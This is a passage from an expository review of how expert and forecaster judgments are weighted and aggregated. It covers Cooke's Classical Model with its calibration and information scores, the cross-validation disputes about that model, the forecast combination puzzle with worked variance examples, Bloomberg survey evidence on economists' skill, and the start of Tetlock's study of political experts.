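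The weighted aggregate had the highest AUC, at 0.985. The best Bayesian networks reached 0.94, and the logistic regressions about 0.83. Adding the forecaster's record and the days remaining to the networks did not help.

The comparison favored the aggregate, which pools everyone's forecasts. The models received one forecast at a time and its distance from the aggregate, without the direction, so a forecast of 0.6 at a distance of 0.2 could mean an aggregate of 0.4 or 0.8. The networks also needed their variables in coarse bins, and the best one had six levels for the forecast and four for the distance. Martin estimates that cutting the forecast from 120 levels to 10 loses about 40% of its information. The result still shows that the project's formula is a strong baseline. Martin did not tune it to this dataset, although its settings came from earlier work on the same tournament.

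Recalibration had no part in the 0.985. It never changes the order of the forecasts, and AUC depends only on the order.

A forecaster's record may still be useful, although it gave no further information about the outcome in the networks once the other variables were known, and the regression shrank its coefficient to zero. A good record makes a forecast more believable, whether the forecast is 0.9 or 0.1, but does not make the event itself more likely. The effects at high and low forecasts therefore cancel in a regression without an interaction term between record and forecast. Martin recommends trying such terms. The record affects the aggregate through the weights, but Martin's comparison has no equal-weight aggregate, so it is unclear how much of the 0.985 is due to the weights.

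## Test-question weights in Cooke's Classical Model

The Good Judgment Project could weight people by their track records because its questions resolved within months. Studies of engineering and environmental risk can rarely do this. A government that wants to know how much an ice sheet will add to sea levels can assemble perhaps ten specialists, but they have no scored forecasts, and it may take decades to find out who was right. The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, addresses this by giving the specialists a test. Researchers have since used the model in more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects from volcanoes to public health.

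Each expert answers the real questions, which the study is meant to answer, and test questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions or will learn them during the study. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who gives 20, 50 and 90 thinks there is a 5% chance that the quantity is below 20, an even chance that it is below 50, and a 5% chance that it is above 90.

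### Scoring ten test questions

The three percentiles create four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The calibration score measures how far the actual shares depart from these. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, gives the formula:

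statistic = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

N is the number of test questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fall in each interval. An empty interval adds zero to the statistic. The calibration score is the statistic's p-value, computed from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

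Suppose expert D answers ten test questions, and the true answers fall 2, 3, 3, 2 across the four intervals. The two outer intervals add 2 × 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.555, and the two inner ones add 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.667) = −0.243. The sum is 0.311, and multiplying by 20 gives 6.22. For expert E, the true answers fall 5, 2, 2, 1. For expert F, they fall 1, 4, 4, 1, the best possible result with ten questions.

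| Expert | Answers in each interval | Statistic | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| E | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 17.92 | 0.0005 |
| F | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

F's 90% ranges missed two answers, D's missed four and E's missed six, but F's calibration score is eight times D's, and D's is about 220 times E's. If calibration alone set the weights, F would get 89%, D 11% and E about 0.05%.

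The score does not measure how close the experts' best guesses came to the truth. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, give the example of an expert whose median is exactly right on nine of ten questions. By convention, an answer equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so the pattern could be 1, 9, 0, 0. That pattern scores about 0.003, much lower than D's score.

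Ten questions are usually enough to detect very bad calibration. Cooke simulated overconfident experts whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, the same share as D's. Such an expert outscores a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time on ten questions and 24% on five.

The score is much worse at ranking good experts, and adding questions doesn't fix this. On a long test, a perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, because that is how p-values behave when the hypothesis is true. Two such experts' scores would therefore differ at least twofold half the time and at least tenfold one time in ten.

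### Information, and who gets any weight

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat background distribution, or with one that is flat on a logarithmic scale. For a flat background, the score on one question is

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where pᵢ is 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05, and rᵢ is the fraction of the background range that the interval covers. The background range stretches from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, or to the true answer if that lies outside, plus 10% at each end.

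If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 has an information score of 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the information. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that the measure has to change slowly so that calibration dominates. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, whereas calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Even if E's ranges were narrow enough to give E three times D's information score, D would get 98.7% of their combined weight.

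An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration falls below a cutoff. The theory requires a cutoff so that, in the long run, experts get the best expected score by stating what they believe, but it doesn't determine its value. The usual solution, which Cooke (2008) credits to Simon French in *Response to discussants*, is to choose the cutoff that gives the aggregate the highest combined score (calibration times information) on the test questions. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Some analysts instead fix the cutoff at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it low enough to include everyone.

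Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of damage to the US Great Lakes from invasive species that arrived by ship. Nine experts answered 13 test questions and 41 real ones. Their calibration scores ranged from less than two billionths to 0.45. Two experts received weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and the other seven received zero. On the test questions, the equal-weight aggregate had a calibration score of 0.04, and the weighted aggregate had a score of 0.93. On the real questions, the two aggregates had similar medians, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights. Discarding seven experts therefore mainly made the answer look more certain, which is an improvement only if the other two are as well calibrated on the real questions as they were on the test.

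### Global weights and item weights

The Classical Model comes in two main versions. Global weights use each expert's average information over all the test questions, so each expert has one weight for the whole study. They are past-accuracy weights with a very short past. Item weights use the information on each question separately:

item weight = calibration score × information on this question

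These weights are therefore question-specific. They also work on questions whose answers nobody can ever check, because information depends only on the percentiles an expert gives, not on the answer.

Suppose G and H have the same calibration score and the same average information, so global weights count them equally on every question. On one question, G gives 40, 50 and 60 while H gives 30, 50 and 70, with a background range of 0 to 100. Their information scores are 1.15 and 0.55, so item weights give G 68% and H 32%. If H gives the narrower range on the next question, H gets more weight there.

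Item weights therefore follow an expert's stated precision on a question, not demonstrated accuracy on it. The calibration score, the only part that depends on having been right, is the same for every question. G may know this subject better than H, or may just be more sure of it. Nothing penalizes a range that is too narrow on a real question, because calibration comes only from the test questions. As Cooke says, item weights should help if experts are surer when they know more. Cooke also reports anecdotal evidence that item weights improve on global weights as experts get more training in stating probabilities.

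Some evidence suggests that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues studied another team in the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Participants gave each event a probability, with a lower and an upper bound. Among people who had answered at least 20 questions, the average width of these bounds was not significantly correlated with average Brier score at the 5% level. But this compares different people, whereas item weights need each expert to give narrower ranges on the questions they know best. People could differ in how confident they generally are and still know which of their own answers were less reliable.

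### Weights that beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. They scored each aggregate by multiplying its calibration score by its information score. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study. The geometric mean of the ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score was 3.4 for global weights and 3.9 for item weights.

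These results are in-sample, since the same test questions were used to set the weights, choose the cutoff and score the aggregate. The advantage still wasn't guaranteed, because the weights have to follow the experts' own scores and can't be set to whatever values fit best.

Item weights scored higher than global weights in 14 of the 33 studies, lower in 6, and the same in 13. In 12 of the ties, the single best expert got all the weight, so there was nothing for item weights to vary. Relying on one expert loses the gain from averaging, but Colson and Cooke argue that adding a second expert to a very good one often just dilutes the good one's forecast. This is plausible in panels like these, where the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst one's.

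### The cross-validation dispute

The real questions in these studies rarely get answers, so the closest substitute for an out-of-sample test is cross-validation, which uses some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the aggregate. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen was the first to ask for such a test. He also asked whether the method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question. Clemen took 14 of the 45 studies then available, removed one test question at a time, reset the weights using the others, and predicted the answer to the one removed. Performance weights won in 9 of the 14 studies. If there were no real difference, they would win at least that many about 21% of the time.

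In the 2008 reply, Cooke argued that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the new weights are then used to predict that question. Cooke's later papers illustrate this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight and the aggregate is 0.5. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as likely to be right as the second. The aggregate then gives heads a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the removed tail 0.32. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted aggregate look (0.32/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01 times as good as it should.

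The example is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes that heads and tails came out exactly even. If all ten tosses had been heads, the weights would still have favored the right expert after one toss was removed. Averaged over every sequence the coin could produce, the procedure correctly estimates how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth. However, this reasoning applies only to scores that add up question by question, and the calibration score doesn't, so Cooke may still be right about the Classical Model. The example also shows how unstable the weights are. In a study of how pollutants disperse in air, removing one of 23 test questions could move one expert's weight from 0.77 to anywhere between 0.41 and 1.

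Cooke instead split the test questions in half, set the weights on one half and scored them on the other, then swapped the halves. In 13 studies with at least 16 test questions, performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that assumes the two halves of a study are independent, and they have the same experts. Performance weights won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. If we leave out the split studies, the chance of winning nine or more of eleven by luck is about 3%, which is still decent evidence.

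Other researchers got mixed results by removing questions one at a time. In 2008, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies. A year later, their paper *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* found no significant difference from equal weights across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke point out that some of the figures don't match the output of Cooke's own software for the same studies.

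Clemen's other question, about honesty, led to a disagreement over what a good expert is. Cooke objects to scoring each question separately, as the Brier score does, and gives the example of two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first, it rains on exactly the stated share of days in each group. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Converted to the scale used here, where lower is better, their Brier scores are 0.168 and 0.083. Cooke considers it a fault in the scoring that the second forecaster scores better despite being badly calibrated.

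But the second forecaster knows much more about the weather. Anyone who noticed the pattern could extremize those forecasts and get a nearly perfect score, whereas recalibration could not improve the first forecaster's. After 1,000 forecasts, the Brier score is the better guide. With ten test questions, there is too little data to work out a correction for each expert, so it makes more sense to favour people whose probabilities can be used without one.

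### Better information, worse calibration

Colson and Cooke cross-validated the same 33 studies. For each study, they set global weights on every possible subset of about 80% of the test questions, usually 8 out of 10, and scored the aggregate on the rest. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The typical ratio of scores fell from 3.4 in-sample to 1.4 on the held-out questions. Colson and Cooke chose 80% because the weights are more stable at that size and closer to those of the full study, but it is also one of the two training sizes at which performance weights scored higher most often. Averaged over all training sizes, performance weights scored higher in 23 studies.

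The advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. On new questions, the weighted aggregates had about twice the information of the equal-weight ones but only about three quarters of their calibration score. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, even though their average calibration score was 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. The case for performance weights therefore depends on multiplying the calibration and information scores together. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that a test set of two questions is too small to measure calibration well, so the difference in information tends to decide the result. Someone who most fears an overconfident answer could reasonably choose equal weights based on the same results.

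One way round this is to compare how close the medians came to the truth, which the weights weren't designed to improve. Colson and Cooke report a cross-validation by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani that tried every possible split in 62 studies. The performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weight one in 74% of about 75 million predictions. The predictions overlap heavily, so the effective sample size is closer to 62 than to 75 million, but the result favours performance weights on a measure that doesn't reward narrow ranges.

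The evidence for item weights is weaker than for global weights. Analysts use item weights more often, but the large cross-validations by Eggstaff and by Colson and Cooke tested only global weights, which are easier to program. Colson and Cooke list a cross-validation of item weights as future work. In Cooke's 2022 update, item weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 53 of 58 studies, but this comparison is again in-sample.

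Hemming and colleagues, who work outside Cooke's group, applied several versions of the method to 58 people in eight groups who had forecast 13 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching at a given reef. The median combined score was 0.41 for equal weights, 0.50 for global weights with an optimized cutoff, and 0.60 for item weights with an optimized cutoff. Calibration was the same for all three, so the gain came from information. Without a cutoff, item weights had lower calibration than equal weights (0.27 against 0.36), as would be expected if some people narrowed their ranges without knowing more. Hemming and colleagues used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to score them, and they conclude that improvement is not guaranteed.

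### When the test questions predict the real ones

Researchers have the most trouble checking whether experts who score well on the test questions also answer the real questions well. They later learned the true answers to the real questions in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 later studies. Cross-validation shows that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others, but test questions are usually more like each other than like the real ones.

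In the Great Lakes study, for example, the test questions were about quantities such as the weight of commercially landed fish in 2006, which government agencies published later. Some of the real questions were about the same quantities in 2025. Others were about what they would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species. Knowing the fisheries well should help with all of these, but the last kind also requires judging cause and effect, which the test didn't cover.

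Scores on test questions clearly don't carry over to the real questions when the test is too general. Cooke and colleagues' original 1988 study found that experts do no better than non-experts on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that scores on them don't predict performance in the expert's own field. Hemming and colleagues recommend test questions that draw on the same knowledge as the real ones and have the same format. The test questions should preferably be about future measurements rather than past ones, and at least two people who know the field should review them.

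The method is more likely to work if it measures a habit, such as giving ranges that are too narrow, because a habit could persist from one question to the next even when knowledge doesn't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether experts differ consistently within a study. They randomly shuffled the experts' answers to each test question among the members of a panel, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. The real panel's average calibration exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the differences between experts were just noise.

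This is strong evidence that some people are consistently better calibrated than others, at least across one set of test questions in one study. In Cooke's 2022 update, the panels' worst scores were the hardest to reproduce by shuffling, so the case for ignoring very poor experts is stronger than the case for giving all the weight to the best one. The tournament evidence on whether skill persists covers a longer period, but those forecasters kept answering the same kind of question.

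Analysts have few good alternatives to test questions for weighting experts. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review reports that experts' ratings of each other reflected publications and years of experience but not performance, and that weights based on citations could produce very poorly calibrated aggregates.

An analyst can also roughly predict whether the weights will help. In the 49 studies, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights out of sample when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high when it was below. The numbers of experts and test questions mattered less. Colson and Cooke suggest running the cross-validation within each study and considering equal weights if performance weights fail it. Performance weights would have failed in a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, where global weights scored 1.7 times as high as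 equal weights in-sample but less than half as high on questions left out of the weighting.

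## Economists in the Bloomberg survey against their own average

When researchers weight economists by their past accuracy, the combined forecast is often less accurate than the plain average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Past-accuracy weights ought to suit economists better than they suit Cooke's expert panels, because the same firms forecast the same figures every month and official statistics soon show who was closest.

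*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that simple combinations are hard to beat. In a 1982 competition with 1,001 data series, the plain average outperformed the individual methods. In the more recent M4 competition, a plain average came third on yearly series, in a field that included much more complicated methods. Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts, also appears to use plain averages (Elliott and Liao, 2025, *Combining Forecasts*).

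### The best weights for two forecasters

In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasters who are both unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Call the errors e₁ and e₂, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². Their covariance c measures how far the two forecasters err in the same direction at the same time. If the first forecaster gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the aggregate's error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂. Its variance is

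V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for w gives the best weight:

w* = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

If the error variances are 1.0 and 1.2 and the covariance is 0.8, then w* = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3, so the better forecaster gets two thirds of the weight. The aggregate's error variance is then 0.933, compared with 0.95 under equal weights and 1.0 for the better forecaster alone. Equal weights therefore achieve three quarters of the possible improvement over the better forecaster, without any data on who is better.

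If the errors are more closely related, the formula can give the weaker forecaster a zero or even negative weight. With a covariance of 1.0 the best weights are 1 and 0. With 1.05 they are 1.5 and −0.5, so the best aggregate moves away from the weaker forecaster's number. A small mistake in measuring the covariance can therefore change the weights a lot.

### How estimation error uses up the gain

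In practice nobody knows the variances and the covariance, so the weights have to come from past errors. The cost of a wrong weight follows from rewriting the variance formula:

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² × (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

The last bracket is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, which is 0.6 in the example. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that estimating the weight increases the combined forecast's error variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of this difference, provided the weight is independent of the new forecasts. Regressing past outcomes on past forecasts gives a weight with a variance of about 0.933 / (0.6 × T), where T is the number of past forecasts, so the added error variance is about 0.933 / T.

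The best weights gain at most 0.0167 over equal weights. The estimated weights break even when 0.933 / T = 0.0167, which gives T = 56. That is almost five years of monthly forecasts or 14 years of quarterly ones. With 20 past forecasts, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.28 and would favour the worse forecaster more than a quarter of the time.

A simpler formula ignores the covariance and weights each forecaster by the inverse of their error variance, much like weighting by inverse Brier scores. In the example, this gives weights of 0.545 and 0.455. These aren't the best weights, but they require fewer estimates and are much more stable. If the errors are normally distributed, the variance of the estimated weight is about 14 times smaller than with the formula that includes the covariance. The table shows the expected error variance of the aggregate.

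| Past forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated best weights | Estimated weights, ignoring covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.946 |
| 56 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.943 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| 200 | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.942 |

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this kind of estimation error and recommend ignoring the covariances. The example supports them, but the simpler weights beat equal weights by less than 1%. Smith and Wallis also note that in one of Stock and Watson's examples, the plain average's advantage was too small to matter in practice.

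More forecasters mean more weights to estimate. Elliott and Liao calculate that estimating weights for m forecasters from T past forecasts each raises the aggregate's expected squared error by a fraction (m − 1)/T in the best case, or 6% for seven forecasters with 100 past forecasts each. They then drew random sets of error correlations for seven equally accurate forecasters whose errors were positively related. Nearly all of the possible gains from weighting were smaller than 6%. Even with 200 past forecasts, when estimation adds 3%, the added error exceeded the gain about 90% of the time.

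Elliott and Liao also tested real forecasts of GDP growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 quarters in common. On the data used to set the weights, the estimated weights necessarily beat the plain average. Out of sample, the plain average was better in about half of the groups. The groups share many members, so they provide much less evidence than 6,648 independent groups would, but the two methods seem to perform about equally well. The forecasters had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently.

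Elliott and Liao find that when large gains are possible, the best approach is usually to drop some forecasters and average the rest. Most of Budescu and Chen's improvement also came from doing this.

Changes in the economy are another possible cause of the puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that structural breaks can make the estimated weights unstable, so weights that suited one decade may not suit the next. Weights also adjust late, because nobody can score a one-year-ahead forecast until a year has passed.

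### Specialists, generalists and good years

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, tested whether any single forecaster could beat the plain average. They used forecasts of 14 US variables, including GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and home sales, from Bloomberg's survey of economists. The records began between 1997 and 2010 and ran to 2019, with 111 to 254 observations per variable. They merged the forecasts of economists at the same firm, kept only those made 7 to 10 days before the official release, and dropped firms with fewer than five forecasts of a variable. That left between 38 firms (for average hourly earnings) and 153 (for nonfarm payrolls, the monthly count of jobs outside farming).

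They compared each firm's squared errors with those of a simple statistical model that predicts a variable from its previous value, and with those of the equal-weight average of all the firms' forecasts that month. The average is harder to beat because some of the firms' errors cancel out. For most variables, the typical firm's squared error was 10% to 30% larger than the average's, so a firm had to forecast much better than its typical peer to match the average.

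Qu and colleagues looked for three kinds of skill:

- Specialist skill is beating the average on one variable or on a group of similar ones, such as the four housing variables. It could come from private information or from close study of a narrow subject.
- Generalist skill is beating the average across many variables taken together. Few firms could have private information about all of them, so this would suggest better analysis of public information.
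- Event-specific skill is beating the average over a short period, such as one year of a financial crisis.

A generalist should be weighted by past accuracy, and a specialist by predicted skill on the question at hand. Event-specific skill is hard to use because the weight would have to rise before the event, and the evidence of skill arrives afterwards.

There is a theoretical reason to expect firms to specialize. A firm can process only so much information, so giving more attention to housing leaves less for inflation. In recessions, news about the whole economy becomes more valuable, so some firms might forecast well on all variables only then. A firm can also get lucky more easily in a single year, because correctly guessing one big shock to the economy may make it look good on ten variables at once.

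### Why a search for the best firm finds lucky ones

Suppose 100 firms are all exactly as accurate as the average. If we test each one separately at the 5% level, about five will look significantly better by luck. A newspaper story about the economist who predicted the last crash usually comes from a similar search over many economists and many possible crashes.

Qu and colleagues therefore compared the best firm's lead over the benchmark with the largest lead that luck alone would produce. They divided each firm's average lead by a measure of how much that lead varied, and took the largest result. They then multiplied blocks of the data by random numbers that average zero, which removes any real advantage but keeps the correlations between firms. Repeating this many times shows how large the biggest scaled lead gets when no firm has a real advantage. A firm counts as better than the benchmark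 only if its scaled lead exceeds the biggest one in 90% of these simulations.

A firm tested alone at the 10% level needs a lead of about 1.3 standard errors. After the correction, the best of 100 independent firms needs about 3.1, and the best result in a search over 1,000 comparisons needs about 3.7.

### What they found

Economists have some skill. Of the 43 firms with at least 24 forecasts on each of five or more variables, 42 beat the statistical model on at least one variable. But only two beat the plain average on any variable, and 36 were significantly worse than it on at least one. The test allowed for the number of variables but not the number of firms. If all 43 firms were only as good as the average, about four would be expected to beat it by luck at the 10% level, so the two that did are weak evidence that any firm is better than the average.

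Before any correction for multiple testing, firms were significantly better than the survey average in 28 of 1,273 firm-variable pairings, or 2%. If the firms were only as good as the average, luck alone would produce significantly better results in 5% of pairings. Firms were significantly worse than the average in 410 pairings, or 32%.

The table has the results after Qu and colleagues corrected for searching over firms.

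| Kind of skill | Better than the average | Worse than the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist, 14 variables tested separately | 1 firm on consumption, 1 on payrolls | 47 cases |
| Specialist, 5 groups of similar variables | None | 45 cases |
| Generalist, 121 firms across all monthly variables | None | 36 firms |

The evidence for the two specialists is unconvincing. With 14 separate tests, we should expect about one false winner. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which won on payrolls, reported forecasts only during 2005. It was the only winner when Qu and colleagues searched all the firms and monthly variables together, and no firm won when they required at least 25 forecasts per firm.

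The evidence for event-specific skill is slightly better. When each of 17 years was tested separately, at least one firm beat the average in 2015, 2018 and 2019. Commerzbank's result in 2018 and JP Morgan's in 2019 still held after correcting for the search over years as well as firms. But a weight based on the 2018 result would have favoured the wrong bank in 2019.

Qu and colleagues suggest that professional forecasters use similar data and broadly similar methods, which makes it hard for anyone to stand out. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, whose rankings did persist from season to season, probably differed much more in knowledge and effort.

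The Bloomberg study seems to have remained a working paper. Timmermann (2026) lists two later journal articles by the same three economists on comparing forecasts, but no published version of the Bloomberg study.

### Weights could still help when nobody beats the average

Qu and colleagues conclude that decision makers should rely on the plain average when they can, rather than on one forecaster, even one with a good record. Their results support that advice, but they didn't test a weighted average, which can beat equal weights even when no individual does. In the two-forecaster example, the individual error variances of 1.0 and 1.2 are both worse than the plain average's 0.95, but weights of 2/3 and 1/3 improve on the plain average.

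A firm deserves extra weight if it forecasts better than its peers, even if its forecasts are poor. Qu and colleagues decided against a method that looks for such firms because it might pick out forecasters who were only less bad than the others. That is a good reason if the aim is to find an outstanding forecaster, but not if the aim is to decide how much weight each forecaster should get.

Removing the 36 firms that were significantly worse than the average across all variables would not necessarily make the average more accurate, since weaker forecasters can still improve it.

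Still, the gain from weights in a large panel is probably tiny. Suppose 50 firms share an error with a variance of 0.9, caused by surprises that none of them can foresee. Half of them add an independent error with a variance of 0.1, and the other half add one of 0.3. Individual firms then have error variances of 1.0 and 1.2, as before. The plain average has an error variance of 0.904, and the best possible weights reduce it only to 0.903, because averaging already removes almost all of the independent error and no weights can remove the shared error.

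The test could also easily miss a modest advantage. Suppose a firm's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the average's, which is about right for the 50 firms above. With 254 months of data and 100 firms in the search, the firm would need a squared error about 17% lower than the average's to have an even chance of passing. With a 5% advantage, it would need more than 200 years of monthly forecasts to have the same chance.

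Qu and colleagues checked their test's power with simulations, and it often detected the simulated differences in accuracy 70% to 80% of the time. But those differences were large. With 100 forecasters, one variable and 200 periods, the worse forecasts had squared errors about 46% larger than the better ones. So the study is good evidence that there were no outstanding forecasters, but weak evidence against small, lasting differences between forecasters.

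### Studies that look for lasting differences

Other researchers have asked whether some economists forecast better than others, without requiring anyone to beat the average. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, recount that Herman Stekler found significant differences among 24 US forecasters in 1987. Three years later Roy Batchelor showed that Stekler had used the wrong test statistic, and that the differences were not significant with the right one.

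A later method randomly reassigns the forecasts in each round of a survey among the participants, which shows how much their long-run scores would differ if everyone were equally good. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan applied it in 2012 to 309 forecasters in the US survey. Most looked equally good, although a small group was very poor. Aidan Meyler found little evidence that some forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey were better than others.

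*Are Some Forecasters’ Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better* uses a similar shuffle on the US survey and finds more skill. For point forecasts of output growth and inflation at four horizons, the top forecaster's score was within the range expected from luck in seven of eight cases. The score at the 25th percentile, which marks the boundary of the best quarter, was better than that range in seven of eight. Most of the tests on probability forecasts showed the same pattern. This suggests that quite a few forecasters are somewhat better than the rest, while the top one is often there partly by luck. It favours giving many forecasters modest extra weight over looking for a single best one.

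Rich and Tracy found systematic differences in the European survey that depended on conditions. They modelled each participant's error measure in a given period as

participant's error = α + λ × average error of all participants

plus random noise. If everyone is equally good, α is 0 and λ is 1 for all of them. Suppose a participant has α = −0.2 and λ = 1.5. When the average error is 0.2, theirs is 0.1, and when the average is 1.0, theirs is 1.3. This person is better than the others in calm times and worse in turbulent ones. Rich and Tracy found forecasters of this type and of the opposite type.

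A single weight based on past accuracy would not distinguish between these two types. Question-specific weights could, but setting them would require knowing in advance whether the coming year will be calm.

Rich and Tracy also found that people who forecast one of GDP growth, inflation and unemployment well tended to forecast the others well. The link was stronger for full probability distributions than for single-number forecasts. This is some evidence that skill transfers, at least between closely related economic subjects. Budescu and Chen found hardly any such link in the same survey, but they measured each person's contribution to the crowd, not accuracy alone.

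Forecasters can also have lasting habits that don't make them more accurate. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) examines growth forecasts that economists gave to Bloomberg and treats each one's distance from the median as personal judgment. Economists who were above the median for the first official estimate of growth tended to stay above it for the second and third, but their judgment didn't seem to improve accuracy.

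Ban and Mansour (2018), in *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, studied stock analysts' forecasts of the quarterly earnings of large companies. The analysts differed only modestly in skill, but many had a significant individual bias. An analyst whose forecasts are always 5% too high is as useful as an unbiased one once the 5% is subtracted. Using both the skill differences and the biases made the aggregate 20% to 30% more accurate than the plain average. The study was retrospective, and the combined figure doesn't separate the gain from weighting by skill from the gain from correcting bias. Since the differences in skill were modest, the bias corrections probably accounted for much of the improvement.

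## Tetlock's political experts inside and outside their specialties

All the firms in the Bloomberg survey forecast economic figures, so their results can't show whether skill carries over to a very different subject. Philip Tetlock collected better evidence on this before the Good Judgment Project. Between 1984 and 2003, he ran a series of small forecasting tournaments in which experts forecast events in their own specialty and in regions they knew much less about. He published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*.

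The book bears on whether specialists forecast their own region better than well-read outsiders do, and on whether people who are accurate in their specialty are also accurate elsewhere. The answers can differ, because specialists as a group might be no better than outsiders even if some people forecast well everywhere and others badly. In that case, forecasters would deserve extra weight for their records, including records on other subjects, but not for being specialists.

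### The experts and their questions

The 284 participants included government officials, professors and journalists, with politics ranging from Marxist to libertarian, according to Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

The typical question had three possible outcomes. For example, experts had to say whether a government would lose ground, keep its position or gain strength at the next election, or whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Most questions resolved within one, three or five years.

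Tetlock counts 28,000 predictions in the study, while the Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361. The larger number is about three times the smaller, so it probably includes each outcome of a question as a separate prediction. The average expert answered nearly 100 questions.

Tetlock compared the experts with a "chimp" that gives every outcome a probability of one third, and they barely beat it. This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds because exactly one of the three outcomes happens on every question, so a constant forecast of one third is perfectly calibrated. An expert can beat it only through discrimination, and every calibration error reduces that advantage. Collins also reports an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan that the questions were hard and the answer options were all sensible, and that experts would have beaten the chimp easily if some of the options had been absurd.

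Experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters. But they did worse than simple rules that extended the recent past into the future, and much worse than statistical models.

### Specialists did no better than well-read outsiders

Tetlock called experts forecasting outside their specialties "dilettantes." According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, they were about as accurate as specialists. Tetlock wrote, as quoted in The New Atlantis, "We reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly." He added that there was no reason to expect contributors to top journals to read a developing situation better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers.

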